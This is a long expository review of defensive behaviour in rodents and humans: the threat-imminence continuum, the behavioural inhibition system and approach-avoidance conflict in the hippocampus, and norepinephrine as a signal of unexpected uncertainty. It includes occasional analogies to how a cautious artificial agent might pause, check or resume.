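Hoffman and colleagues found that the same noise can have very different effects depending on the animal's state. Eight mice received ten shocks in a chamber, while another eight spent the same time there without shocks. Four days later, all 16 returned to the chamber and heard bursts of white noise. The shocked mice had been freezing, but they reached their top speed within about a second of the noise starting. The other mice barely reacted. The groups did not differ in the number of rapid darts, so the earlier shocks seem to have made the bursts of movement stronger rather than more frequent.

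### A cat above the burrow

The psychologists Robert and Caroline Blanchard studied what happens after a predator leaves. They kept groups of rats in a visible burrow system, which had an open surface and tunnels that the researchers could see into, and put a cat on the surface. *The characterization and modelling of antipredator defensive behavior* reports that the rats fled into the burrows and stopped moving. At first they also gave ultrasonic cries about half the time, but the cries died away over one to two hours. The rats later began to investigate the surface where they had seen the cat.

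This investigation is risk assessment. The cat was no longer visible but might still have been nearby, and a rat that stayed underground could not find out whether it was. The sequence also shows that animals can move back down the continuum as a threat recedes. The return can be slow. In *Antipredator behavior of Swiss-Webster mice in a visible burrow system* (Blanchard, Parmigiani and colleagues, 1995), mice stayed in their burrows for 14 hours or more after seeing a cat.

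When the Blanchards' rats started eating on the surface again, they ate in shorter bouts, whereas Fanselow's rats had made their meals larger. The results may differ because Fanselow's rats had to work for access to each meal and so gained by making fewer trips. A rat that can return to its food easily may do better to eat briefly and look around often.

Rodents' reactions to a cat also vary with the strength of the evidence of danger. *Are physiological and behavioural responses to stressors displayed concordantly* reports that wild urban rodents reacted much less than the Blanchards' laboratory rats had. But the wild animals encountered only cues of a cat, which are weaker evidence than the cat itself.

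### Where novelty belongs on the continuum

An unfamiliar place contains no known predator, but an animal cannot be sure it is safe there. *Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* places novel surroundings in the pre-encounter mode because a predator is more likely to turn up there than in a burrow. Lizards in a new environment keep to the edges, flick their tongues and change posture. They freeze when a threat appears, and if it catches them they may thrash about or shed their tails.

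In this mode, animals continue their usual activities but change the risky parts. *Housework or vigilance?* describes a similar adjustment by bilbies, burrowing Australian marsupials. They kept using burrows that a feral cat had visited, but for about five days they spent a smaller share of their time there on maintenance, which can distract them from an approaching predator.

This account does not easily explain the behaviour of Barnett's wild rats, which were wary of new objects on familiar paths but not of strange areas. If novelty matters only because it makes a predator more likely, a strange area should have made the rats at least as cautious as a new object did.

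The noise in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment was new to all the mice, but it made the frightened ones run and barely affected the others. It can therefore make sense for an animal to investigate something new in a safe place but flee from it in a dangerous one.

### Short warnings and escape

If imminence includes closeness in time, a signal just before a shock should produce more extreme behaviour than one well before it. Signals work this way in feeding and sexual behaviour, where a short wait produces the behaviour of the final stage. Fanselow and colleagues tested the idea in 24 rats. Eight heard a 10-second tone before each of three shocks, eight heard a three-minute tone, and eight received shocks without a tone.

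The rats with the short tone froze when they heard it again, and did not try to escape. In the original chamber, the median rat in this group froze for 98% of the tone's first 10 seconds, compared with 48% in the group with the long tone. The measure of sudden movement had clearly registered the rats' reactions to the shocks, so it should have detected escape attempts during the tone.

Fanselow and colleagues attribute the difference to the animal's goal. A feeding animal gains by reaching the final stage, while prey gain by avoiding it. The researchers also argue that animals rarely survive enough encounters with the same danger to learn its timing.

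With more training, rats do learn it. Chu, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *A fear conditioned cue orchestrates a suite of behaviors in rats*, trained 24 rats over 16 sessions while the rats poked their noses into a port for food. One 10-second sound always preceded a shock, a second did so a quarter of the time and a third never did. By the last session, the sound that always preceded a shock made the rats freeze, but also run, jump and rear. These active responses were most common in the last five seconds of the sound, when the shock was close.

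This result supports the idea that closeness in time matters, but it contradicts the view that only contact or a sudden change can produce circa-strike behaviour. It also shows that the modes overlap, since the same signal produced both freezing and running. Female rats froze only early in the sound, while males froze throughout.

### Human freezing under uncertain timing

People also become stiller under threat. In *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, Koppold, Ehlers and colleagues (2026) recruited 235 adults to stand on a platform that measured their sway. A blinking dot warned that a figure was about to appear on a screen and might draw either a gun or a phone. Participants had to press a button quickly if they saw a gun and do nothing if they saw a phone. With one of the figures, a mistake could bring an electric shock.

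Participants swayed less and their hearts beat more slowly when the dot signalled a threat than when it signalled safety. Their skin also conducted electricity better, a sign of bodily arousal. Koppold and colleagues interpret this combination as preparation for action, which would mean that human freezing involves more than stopping.

One version of the threatening dot blinked faster as the time for the figure to appear got closer, while another gave no such clue. Participants froze about equally to both. This may mean uncertainty about timing has little effect on freezing, but 80% of the trials lasted nine seconds and the others lasted three or six. Anyone who noticed this could predict, after seven seconds, when the figure would appear. Koppold and colleagues suspect that participants learned some of the timing.

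The risk of a shock made participants respond to a gun about a hundredth of a second faster. It also made them mistakenly press the button in response to a phone about 16% of the time, compared with 3% when no shock was possible. An agent that prepares one emergency response may similarly become more likely to use it by mistake.

### Choosing among several responses

Some defences burden an animal far more than others. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010) list the energy it spends on fleeing and the food it misses while watching for predators. An artificial agent could also have several responses, from working more carefully to shutting down. The invented figures below extend Nesse's rule to four options, with the harm, if it happens, set at 1,000 units.

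| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Best when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0% | Below 0.2% |
| Work more carefully | 1 | 50% | 0.2% to 4.75% |
| Pause | 20 | 90% | 4.75% to 60% |
| Shut down | 80 | 100% | Above 60% |

An agent that could only carry on or shut down would do best to shut down whenever the chance of harm exceeded 8%. At 5% it would carry on, with an expected loss of 50 units, but pausing would reduce that to 25. At 10% it would shut down and lose 80 units, but pausing would reduce the expected loss to 30.

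Before choosing a response, the agent would also need to estimate how soon the harm could occur. Pausing ten minutes for a person's answer is useless if the damage will be done in ten seconds.

Freezing needs particular care as a model for machines. It helps a rat because predators notice movement, but stopping does not hide a program from a malicious web page. Stopping can even cause harm, for example if a car halts in fast traffic or a program stops halfway through moving a database. The rat's habit of reaching a wall before it freezes may be more useful to copy. An agent could likewise get to a safe state before stopping, by pulling off the road or undoing the unfinished transfer.

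## The behavioural inhibition system revised around conflict (from 2000)

In Gray's 1982 theory, an animal stopped because events did not match its expectations. When Gray and McNaughton revised the theory in 2000, they made the trigger a conflict between goals active at the same time, such as getting food and avoiding a cat. The behavioural inhibition system, the brain system they proposed to handle such conflicts, halts what the animal is doing, raises its attention and promotes risk assessment.

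A new object can cause a conflict even if the animal has never had food or a shock near it. The object might be useful or dangerous, so it both attracts and repels the animal, as Montgomery had proposed in 1955. An object that only attracted or only repelled the animal would cause no conflict.

In the revised theory, an unexpected reward need not inhibit an animal, because it gives the animal no reason to withdraw. The theory could also explain why the black rats ignored a swapped object, if they noticed the change but did not find it threatening. However, nobody measured how strongly the objects attracted or repelled the rats.

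### From conflict to a decision

Suppose a hungry rat finds a strange box next to its food. In the revised theory, the inhibition system detects two active, incompatible goals, neither clearly stronger than the other. It suppresses both responses, so the rat neither goes on to the food nor runs away, but both goals stay active. The rat becomes more aroused, attends more closely to its surroundings and gives more weight to signs of danger. It sniffs, looks around and stretches towards the box. What it learns strengthens one goal or weakens the other, and the rat then goes on to the food or withdraws.

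The invented figures for Miller's gradients show why the rat has to gather information. Approach was 10 − 0.5d and avoidance was 14 − 1.5d, so the rat stalled at a distance d of 4. Now suppose that conflict makes danger count for a quarter more:

weighted avoidance = 1.25 × (14 − 1.5d)

At a distance of 4, avoidance rises from 8 to 10 while approach stays at 8, and the rat backs away. The extra weight on danger keeps the rat safer but doesn't resolve the conflict, because the two tendencies balance again at about 5.5, where the rat would stall. If the rat then inspects the box and finds it half as dangerous as it seemed, approach is stronger than avoidance all the way to the food. If the box turns out to be twice as dangerous, the rat retreats further.

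### Hidden conflicts in ordinary tasks

Researchers have run many hundreds of experiments on animals with damage to the hippocampus or septum, and the results often disagree. Gray and McNaughton (2000), in *Behavioural effects of large septo-hippocampal lesions*, argue that the amount of conflict in a task explains much of the disagreement. In most experiments where animals had to learn which of two things to choose when both were presented together, those with hippocampal damage learned normally. About a third found an impairment, and most of these had a complication, usually that the animal initially preferred the wrong option or had earlier learned a different rule. Either would make the correct choice compete with another tendency.

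Hippocampal damage did not make animals react less to shock, so insensitivity to pain cannot explain their boldness. In one experiment that Gray and McNaughton describe, rats with this damage turned their heads back and forth between the options less often before choosing. Healthy rats did this often while learning and then gradually stopped. The damaged rats seem to have lost some of the checking that normally comes before a difficult choice.

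But Gray and McNaughton identified many of these conflicts after they knew the results, and they accept that an experimenter may introduce conflict unintentionally. That makes the claim hard to refute. They also acknowledge that an earlier analysis explained much of the same variation by how long an animal had to hold information in memory. In a firmer test, an experimenter would create the conflict deliberately and compare it with each goal alone.

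### Fear for leaving danger, anxiety for approaching it

The revision also redefined fear and anxiety. McNaughton defines fear as the reactions that evolved to get an animal away from danger, including freezing, fleeing and fighting, and anxiety as the reactions that evolved to let it approach danger, including risk assessment. A rat shows fear when it runs from a cat and anxiety when it creeps back to check whether the cat has gone. Because these definitions depend on the function of the behaviour, researchers can apply them without knowing what the rat feels.

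The other dimension of the model is defensive distance, which is how close a danger seems to a particular animal. A timid rat may react to a cat two metres away as a bolder rat would to one at half that distance. In 1994 the researcher Frederico Graeff matched defensive distances to levels of the brain, and placed anxiety at greater distances than fear. McNaughton objected that anti-anxiety drugs alter anxious behaviour at every distance but do not alter fearful behaviour at any. If so, distance cannot distinguish anxiety from fear.

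In 2004 McNaughton and the psychologist Philip Corr therefore published a model with two dimensions, direction and distance. In this model, fear and anxiety each have their own series of brain regions, from the midbrain, which handles the closest dangers, to the frontal cortex, which handles the most distant. McNaughton acknowledges that the model treats the prefrontal cortex as a single unit, although that region makes up a large part of the human brain.

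Fanselow and his colleagues, by contrast, link anxiety to the stage before an animal detects a predator. In the two-dimensional model, a rat can be anxious even when a cat is very near, if it has a reason to go closer. The states can be hard to tell apart in practice. An animal approaching danger sometimes goes still, and McNaughton distinguishes this stillness from freezing by the animal's posture. Software that recorded only movement would not distinguish the two.

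### Conflict or uncertainty

Many researchers tie anxiety to uncertainty instead. The Blanchards, for example, distinguished between how rats behave when a cat is present and how they behave when one might be. On this view, the rats in the burrows were anxious because they could not tell whether the cat had gone.

McNaughton replies that Miller's rats hesitated even though they knew the alley led to both food and shock. He concludes that uncertainty cannot be what distinguishes anxiety from fear, though he accepts that it often helps produce anxiety.

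The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a rat shocked on earlier runs could not be sure whether another shock would come on the next run, or how strong it would be. The experimenter's certainty about the set-up is little evidence that the rat was certain. Conflict and uncertainty also occur together in most natural settings, because an animal that does not know whether a place is dangerous has reasons both to enter it and to stay away.

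An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one group of rats a fixed, fully signalled shock whenever they took food, and a second group unpredictable shocks with nothing to gain. If anti-anxiety drugs changed only the first group's behaviour, that would support McNaughton's view; if they changed only the second's, uncertainty would look like the better explanation.

### A computer game with a sleeping predator

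Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014), in *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, created such a conflict for people. Players moved around a grid of 24 by 16 squares, collecting tokens worth money, while a predator slept in one corner. If it woke and caught them, they lost every token from that round. The opposite corner was safe. Three colours marked predators with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of catching the player, and players had to learn from experience what each colour meant.

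Three groups of healthy volunteers, with 24, 25 and 19 people, all became more cautious as the threat rose, keeping further from the predator and spending more time in the safe corner. The differences grew during each round, as players had more tokens to lose. In the group of 19, who played in a brain scanner, activity in the front part of the left hippocampus also rose with the threat. This part corresponds to the ventral hippocampus in rodents.

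The researchers then compared seven people who had epilepsy and a damaged hippocampus with 12 healthy people. The patients spent less time in the safe corner, and the gap between the groups widened as rounds went on. When the predator woke, it caught the patients 96% of the time and the healthy players 72%. The patients had collected many more tokens by then, so their total earnings were only about a third lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The patients estimated the threat levels about as accurately as the healthy players did, so their boldness is not explained by ignorance of the danger.

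Bach and colleagues studied only seven patients, all taking epilepsy drugs that might reduce anxiety, and could not rule out subtle damage to the amygdala. But the imaging and the patient results point to the same region. *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* (Le Duc, Butler and colleagues, 2025) also reports that damage to the hippocampus disrupts how people decide in such conflicts.

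Activity in the hippocampus rose with the level of threat in the game, as we would expect if the region responded only to danger. The game therefore does not show that the hippocampus detects conflict itself. It also does not settle the dispute about uncertainty, because players never knew whether the predator would wake.

### Paying to look for a bomb

The revised theory gives the hippocampus several jobs: noticing conflict, stopping current behaviour and starting the search for information. Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, designed a gamble to separate them. People saw between 2 and 12 tokens spread over 12 possible positions. A background colour told them how likely it was that somebody had planted a bomb, which could be under any of the 12 positions. The bomb mattered only if it was under a token, so:

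chance of a live bomb = chance that a bomb was planted × tokens/12

A player who accepted the gamble won 10 pence per token if there was no live bomb and lost 120 pence if there was. Rejecting the gamble cost nothing. For 20 pence, the player could look under half the tokens before deciding.

With ten tokens and an even chance that a bomb was planted, the chance of a live bomb is about 42%. Accepting is then worth 58.3 − 50 = 8.3 pence on average. Looking first costs 20 pence but would reveal half of the live bombs and so halve the expected loss. That makes looking the best choice, worth 58.3 − 25 − 20 = 13.3 pence on average.

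In a control condition, people faced the same arrays but only had to guess whether there was a live bomb. They won money for a right guess and lost nothing for a wrong one. This condition had the same uncertainty about the bomb as the other, but no risk of loss.

The researchers trained 39 people, selected those who had learned the task best and who used the option to look, and analysed brain scans from 20. When they could lose money, people accepted fewer gambles than they judged safe in the control condition. The gap was larger in more anxious people (correlation 0.62). Participants looked under the tokens about equally often in both conditions.

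The lower front part of the hippocampus was more active when people rejected a risky gamble, but not when they answered "bomb" in the control condition. Uncertainty about the bomb cannot explain this difference. The difference may reflect conflict, but it may also reflect the decision to avoid a loss.

When people chose to look, activity rose in frontal and parietal cortex and in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. Loh and colleagues found no rise in the hippocampus, even when money was at risk, which counts against the idea that the hippocampus starts the search for information. But paying 20 pence for a clue is a calculated purchase, and may have little in common with a rat stretching towards a strange box. A sample of 20 could also have missed a small effect.

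### Silencing separate pathways in rats

Experiments on rats can control the conflict more tightly and manipulate specific neural connections. In *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict*, Yeates, Leavitt and colleagues (2022) studied two pathways from the ventral hippocampus to the septum, one from CA3 and one from CA1. They used a virus to give neurons a receptor that silences them in response to a drug, then delivered the drug where the pathways reach the septum. Control rats received the same drug but lacked the receptor.

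The rats first learned that one set of cues in a maze meant sugar, another meant a mild shock and a third meant nothing. The researchers then combined the sugar and shock cues in one arm and put the neutral cues in another. Control rats divided their time about equally between the two arms. Rats with the CA3 pathway silenced spent far longer in the arm with the conflicting cues and backed out of it less often. Rats with the CA1 pathway silenced spent more time than control rats in both arms.

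When only one kind of cue was present, all the experimental rats approached sugar and avoided shock about as much as the control rats did. Silencing the CA3 pathway therefore changed how rats behaved when both cues were present, as the revised theory predicts, rather than simply making them want sugar more or fear shock less. Yeates and colleagues could not tell whether the rats were more drawn to the conflicting cues or less held back from them.

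The two pathways had opposite effects when hungry rats found a food pellet in an unfamiliar enclosure. Rats with the CA3 pathway silenced bit the pellet sooner than control rats, and rats with the CA1 pathway silenced took longer. Neither group differed from control rats in a familiar cage. All the rats could still recognise a new arm of a maze and preferred it to familiar ones. Noticing novelty and hesitating because of it therefore seem to depend on different connections.

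Yeates and colleagues argue that the rats with the CA1 pathway silenced took longer because they were busy exploring the enclosure, since they had also explored more freely in the maze. A longer delay usually counts as a sign of anxiety, so the same delay could come from either too much caution or too little.

In earlier experiments by the same group, shutting down all of ventral CA1 made rats avoid the conflicting cues. If the hippocampus only held animals back, the rats should have become more willing to approach. Part of the ventral hippocampus therefore seems to help animals approach despite a conflict. In *Ventral hippocampus to nucleus accumbens shell circuit regulates approach decisions*, Patterson, Khan and colleagues (2025) have since linked approach during conflict to another pathway, from CA1 to the nucleus accumbens shell, a region involved in seeking rewards.

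Silencing either pathway to the septum did not significantly change behaviour in the elevated plus maze, although damage to the ventral hippocampus normally makes rats bolder there. Fear of open, raised places may depend on other connections.

### Pausing in front of a robot

In a 2026 study, neuroscientists at the University of Minnesota recorded activity in the dorsal hippocampus while rats hesitated. Fourteen rats ran along a track to collect food, past a robot that sometimes lunged at them. When the robot attacked, the rats often raced back to the nest. On other runs they paused before reaching the danger zone, then either went on to the food or turned back. Rats that turned back after a pause returned more slowly than on ordinary runs. This fits the distinction between fleeing a danger and cautiously deciding whether to approach one.

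The researchers used the firing of place cells to estimate which part of the track the cells were representing. During a pause, the cells represented the attack zone more strongly if the rat was about to turn back than if it was about to go on. The researchers also found weaker evidence of the same bias earlier in the run, before the rat had stopped.

In the revised theory, conflict stops the animal, which then weighs the danger. These recordings suggest that the animal may start weighing the danger before it pauses, while it is still moving. But the researchers did not change the activity they recorded, so they cannot say whether it caused the rats to turn back. The recordings also came from the dorsal half of the hippocampus, while the evidence on restraint comes mostly from the ventral half.

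When the attacks stopped, the rats turned back less often. The motionless robot was still there for one group, so those rats did not need it to disappear before they became willing to pass it again.

### A role in conflict, but perhaps not a single system

The theory treats the septum and hippocampus as a unit, and the septum supplies the hippocampus with acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. If the unit needs this supply, removing it should make animals bolder. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal Acetylcholine Depletion Has No Effect on Anxiety, Spatial Novelty Preference*, tested 36 rats. They gave 14 a toxin that kills the septal neurons that make acetylcholine, and activity of the enzyme that produces acetylcholine fell by about 80% in the hippocampus.

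The rats behaved like the 22 controls in every test. They ventured just as far along increasingly exposed walkways and took just as long to start eating in three unfamiliar situations. They were also as good at waiting 15 seconds between lever presses. Less selective damage to the septum does change behaviour in tests like these, so the septum's contribution probably depends on its other neurons. The remaining fifth of the enzyme activity may also have been enough to keep the rats' behaviour normal.

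Evidence from patients, brain scans and rats makes it likely that the ventral hippocampus helps settle conflicts between reward and danger. How it does so is less clear. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* lists three proposals: it may inhibit behaviour when it detects a conflict, represent the threat, or suppress the representation of the reward. Damage would make an animal bolder in all three cases, so experiments that only remove the region cannot distinguish between them.

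Damage to the amygdala also changes how people behave in this kind of test, and different pathways out of the ventral hippocampus can have opposite effects. Several partly independent mechanisms could therefore produce the sequence that Gray and McNaughton described. The sequence could still describe cautious behaviour well even if no single brain system controls it.

### Giving an artificial agent something to arbitrate

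Most reinforcement learning agents combine gains and losses into one number and choose the action with the highest total. An action expected to gain 8 and lose 8 therefore has the same value, zero, as one expected to gain 1 and lose 1, although only the first resembles a serious conflict. An inhibition system would have no conflict to resolve in an agent with one objective, because the total doesn't show the gains and losses separately.

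A designer could keep the two estimates separate and measure conflict in a simple way:

conflict = the smaller of the expected gain and the expected loss

The two actions would then score 8 and 1. A 10% error in either estimate would change the total by 0.8 for the larger pair and by 0.1 for the smaller, so the agent would have more reason to check the larger pair first. An action that would gain 8 and lose 1 would also score only 1, and the agent could go ahead.

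An agent with a single goal can also look before it acts, if it knows roughly how likely harm is and how bad it would be. In Loh's gamble, a player who cared only about average winnings would still pay to look under the tokens. Bach and colleagues similarly note that much of their players' caution could have come from trying to earn as much as possible. A separate measure of conflict might help most when the agent's estimates of harm are poor, as they often are in unfamiliar situations.

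The agent also needs a rule for resuming. Suppose somebody asks a program to free disk space, and it finds a large folder that may hold the only copy of their work. It could stop the deletion and look for a backup, then delete the folder if it finds one. If it can't tell whether a backup exists, it could ask the owner or leave the folder alone and free space elsewhere. Without such a rule, the program would stall like Miller's rats. It should also drop any extra weight it gave to danger once the conflict ends, or it would become more cautious with each difficult decision.

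## Norepinephrine and the signal that the world has changed (from 2005)

An animal that has inspected a surprise still has to decide what it means. If it finds a feeding place empty, it should keep its old habit if the food is missing by chance, but give it up if the food has gone for good. In 2005 Angela Yu and Peter Dayan, who build mathematical models of the brain, proposed that the chemical messengers acetylcholine and norepinephrine help the brain tell such cases apart. Norepinephrine, also called noradrenaline, reaches the cortex from a small cluster of brainstem cells called the locus coeruleus.

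### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, give the example of someone who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. The person knows the forecast is sometimes wrong and allows for this expected uncertainty. If the forecast suddenly becomes much less reliable, perhaps because El Niño has begun, the person faces unexpected uncertainty and may do better to look for other signs of rain.

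In the theory, acetylcholine represents expected uncertainty and norepinephrine represents unexpected uncertainty. A first version appeared in the conference paper *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty*.

The evidence for acetylcholine's role came from a test in which a cue shows where a target will probably appear. Animals respond faster when the cue is right than when it is wrong, and the gap is wider for more reliable cues. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, narrowed the gap in rats, while scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, widened it. Both results make sense if more acetylcholine makes a rat trust the cue less.

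Norepinephrine has little consistent effect on that test once animals have learned it, but it matters when the rules change. In 1990 Devauges and Sara trained rats to find their way through a maze by spatial cues, then switched to visual cues without warning. Rats given idazoxan, a drug that raises norepinephrine, learned the new rule sooner than rats given salt water. Yu and Dayan warn that such rats would not learn faster in general, and would also be more likely to believe that a rule had changed when it had not.

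Yu and Dayan knew these results when they built the theory, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. They therefore proposed a new task that combines both kinds of uncertainty. Several coloured arrows appear on each trial, and one colour predicts, imperfectly, where a light will come on. The experimenter occasionally changes the predictive colour and its reliability without saying so.

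### When to abandon a model

A perfect learner would track every colour, every possible reliability and every moment when the rule might have changed. Yu and Dayan considered this too demanding for a brain. Their simpler learner assumes that one colour is the right one, estimates how often it fails, and keeps a running measure of doubt about whether it is still the right colour. It abandons the colour after a failure if:

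NE > ACh/(0.5 + ACh)

ACh is the estimated chance that the cue fails, and NE is the doubt, as a probability between 0 and 1.

The rule compares two possible explanations of the failure. The first is that the old colour is still the right one and failed by chance, which has a weight of (1 − NE) × ACh. The second is that another colour has taken over, which has a weight of NE × 0.5 because the old colour would then point the wrong way half the time. The learner declares a change when the second weight is larger, and rearranging that condition gives the rule. The rule is an approximation that assumes many possible cues and rare changes.

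If a cue is 90% reliable, the probability that it fails three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If it is 60% reliable, the probability is 0.064. If another cue has taken over, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, however reliable the first cue was. Three failures are therefore 125 times as likely with a change as without one if the cue was 90% reliable, but only about twice as likely if it was 60% reliable. A learner that initially put the chance of a change at 1% should raise it to 56% in the first case and 2% in the second.

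The published rule gives the same answer. For the reliable cue, the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Doubt rises from 0.01 to 0.05 after the first failure and 0.20 after the second, so the learner abandons the cue at the third failure. For the unreliable cue, the threshold is about 0.44, and the learner would need 21 failures in a row to abandon it. These figures assume that the estimated reliability stays fixed, whereas the full model revises it after each trial.

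### Simulating too little of each messenger

Yu and Dayan ran their learner through 600 trials with five colours. The predictive colour failed 1% of the time in the first 200 trials, 30% in the next 200 and 15% in the last 200. The learner tracked the changes well, with occasional false alarms when several chance failures came close together.

Halving the norepinephrine signal made the learner late to notice the first change, and it did not respond to the second at all. Its acetylcholine level rose gradually instead, because it treated the growing number of failures as ordinary unreliability. Halving the acetylcholine signal made the learner underestimate how often a good cue fails, so it took ordinary failures as signs of change and kept dropping cues that still worked.

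Halving both signals did less harm than halving either one, because a low threshold partly made up for a weak doubt signal. Sara and her colleagues had similarly found that clonidine, a drug that lowers norepinephrine, reduced the learning and memory impairments caused by damage to the acetylcholine system in animals. This is some of the better evidence that the two messengers work against each other in the way the rule requires, although clonidine acts throughout the brain and could have helped for other reasons.

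### Interrupts and network resets

Norepinephrine neurons also fire in brief bursts during tasks whose rules have not changed. In one such task, monkeys held down a bar and released it only for a rare target, not for a common distractor. The neurons fired in response to targets but not distractors. A theory about changing rules cannot explain this, because the monkeys had long known the rules.

Dayan and Yu, in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, extended the theory to cover these bursts. In a computer, an interrupt stops the current program when an event such as a keystroke occurs, and runs instructions for dealing with that event. They propose that a burst of norepinephrine is a similar interrupt that occurs when the brain's assumption about the current state of a familiar task proves wrong. In the monkeys' task, the default assumption is that the next picture will be a distractor.

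They modelled the size of the burst as:

burst = probability of a target given the evidence/usual probability of a target

If 20% of pictures are targets and the monkey becomes 95% sure that it sees one, the burst is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. If half of the pictures are targets, the burst is only 1.9. Recordings do show weaker bursts when targets are more common. But the bursts are timed more closely to the monkey's action than to the picture, and they disappear if the target requires no action. They may therefore have as much to do with starting an action as with noticing something unexpected.

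Bouret and Sara proposed a broader account in *Network reset*. In crustaceans, chemical messengers can abruptly interrupt the activity of a group of neurons and reorganise them into a different network, which produces different behaviour. Bouret and Sara suggest that bursts from the locus coeruleus do something similar in mammals when attention or behaviour has to shift.

The three theories differ in timescale and in what gets replaced. Dayan and Yu's interrupt handles changes like a traffic light turning red, when a driver has to update their beliefs about the state of the road within seconds or less, but the rules of driving stay the same. Yu and Dayan's original theory covers changes that require replacing the rules themselves, as when a driver finds that everyone now keeps to the other side of the road. Evidence for such a change may build up over minutes or longer. Bouret and Sara's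 reset is as brief as the interrupt, but it replaces a pattern of connections among active neurons. It could be how the brain physically makes either of the other two changes.

### Mice that push a lever for water

*Spatiotemporal dynamics of noradrenaline during learned behaviour* (Breton-Provencher, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) reports that the locus coeruleus has a role both in carrying out a learned task and in learning from the result. MIT News' *How the brain responds to surprising events* describes the design. Mice learned to push a lever when they heard a high tone and leave it alone after a low one. They received water for a correct push and a puff of air to the face or body for a wrong one. The researchers also varied the volume, since mice were less certain about quiet tones.

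The locus coeruleus produced one burst around the push and often another after the outcome. The second burst was small when the mouse got the water it expected, but large when it got an unexpected puff of air. Unexpected water also produced a burst, which suggests that the second burst signals surprise rather than danger.

When the researchers silenced the locus coeruleus, which releases norepinephrine, the mice hesitated more over quiet tones. Norepinephrine had therefore been helping them act despite their uncertainty. If its main effect were to make them cautious, silencing the locus coeruleus should have made them bolder.

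The results after a puff of air are closer to caution. According to MIT News, a mouse that had just received a puff was much less likely to push when it was unsure of a reward. But Breton-Provencher and colleagues report that the signal following a bad outcome improved the mice's sensitivity on the next trial, meaning they told the two tones apart better. In signal detection theory, a mouse that was only more cautious would push less often for both tones, while a more sensitive mouse would push less often for the low tone without giving up as many chances of water. The surprise seems to have made the mice more accurate as well as, or instead of, more reluctant.

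### Rats after a change of rule

Reversal learning tests the original theory more directly. An animal learns that one of two actions brings a reward, and then the experimenter switches the reward to the other action. Norepinephrine seems to help rats adapt to the switch by acting in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps animals predict the results of their choices.

Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Noradrenaline helps the brain switch behavioral strategies* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alessandro Piccin and colleagues measured norepinephrine in this region through an optical fibre. Unexpected rewards after the swap triggered brief bursts, and the size of the bursts predicted how quickly a rat adjusted. When the researchers disrupted the pathway from the locus coeruleus, the rats took longer to adjust. The second result matters more because greater alertness alone might have caused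 both the larger bursts and the faster learning.

The effect appears to be specific to this pathway. *Inhibition of noradrenergic signalling in rodent orbitofrontal cortex impairs the updating of goal-directed actions* (Cerpa and colleagues) reports that rats without norepinephrine in the orbitofrontal cortex had trouble updating their expectations of what each action would bring. Removing dopamine from the same region did not cause this problem, and neither did silencing the norepinephrine supply to a neighbouring part of the frontal cortex.

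Plat, Chevallier and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal noradrenaline supports adaptive learning-rate adjustment in probabilistic reversal learning*, used a version of the reversal task in which rewards also depended on chance, so rats had to distinguish chance outcomes from a change in the rule. According to Bordeaux Neurocampus, rats that lacked norepinephrine struggled after a reversal but still performed well while the rule was stable. Yu and Dayan's simulation with reduced norepinephrine had shown the same pattern.

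However, the rats may have been learning faster rather than replacing one model with another. Plat and colleagues explain the result by the learning rate, which should be low when outcomes are noisy and high when the rules change often. Suppose a rat expects a reward 80% of the time and the true rate falls to 20%. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate takes about seven trials to fall below 50%. With a rate of 0.4, it takes two. But at the higher rate, a single unrewarded trial before the change would cut the estimate from 80% to 48%. A burst that briefly raised the learning rate would help the rat adapt without discarding its old model at any point.

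### Mice that cannot make norepinephrine

None of these tasks measures caution towards something new. Novelty-suppressed feeding does, and researchers have used it to test mice without working norepinephrine.

In *Noradrenergic circuits in the forebrain control affective responses to novelty*, Lustberg, Tillage and colleagues (2020) compared mice that lack the enzyme that turns dopamine into norepinephrine with littermates that had one working copy of the gene and made norepinephrine normally. The mice without the enzyme showed no sign of neophobia in the feeding test. A drug that the body converts into norepinephrine restored neophobia in the same animals as adults, so abnormal development cannot fully explain the result. Guanfacine, which reduces norepinephrine release, also made the littermates less neophobic.

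The same mice moved about less than their littermates in a new environment. Norepinephrine therefore contributed to two seemingly opposite reactions to novelty, reluctance to eat and readiness to explore. A mouse that lacks it may simply react less to anything new.

*Behavioral and Transcriptomic Changes Following Brain-Specific Loss of Noradrenergic Transmission* (Isingrini, Guinaudie and colleagues, 2023) describes mice that could make norepinephrine but could not release it in the brain, because their neurons lacked a protein that loads it into storage. The rest of the body was unaffected. In a feeding test with 52 mice, these mice began eating sooner than normal mice (p = 0.0005). Both groups ate similar amounts in their home cages afterwards, so a difference in hunger is unlikely.

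In the elevated plus maze, by contrast, the mice did not spend significantly more time on the open arms. They also froze more than normal mice in a chamber where they had received shocks the day before. Loss of norepinephrine thus reduced the mice's caution in an unfamiliar arena but increased their learned fear of the place where they had been shocked.

Isingrini and colleagues also tested flexibility. Mice without norepinephrine release needed more trials to learn that the rewarded smell had changed, and more still to stop relying on smells and attend to the digging material. These results support the 2005 theory. But when the researchers moved a hidden platform in a pool of water, these mice learned its new position as quickly as normal mice and remembered it better. The mice had lacked norepinephrine release throughout their development, so other systems may have compensated.

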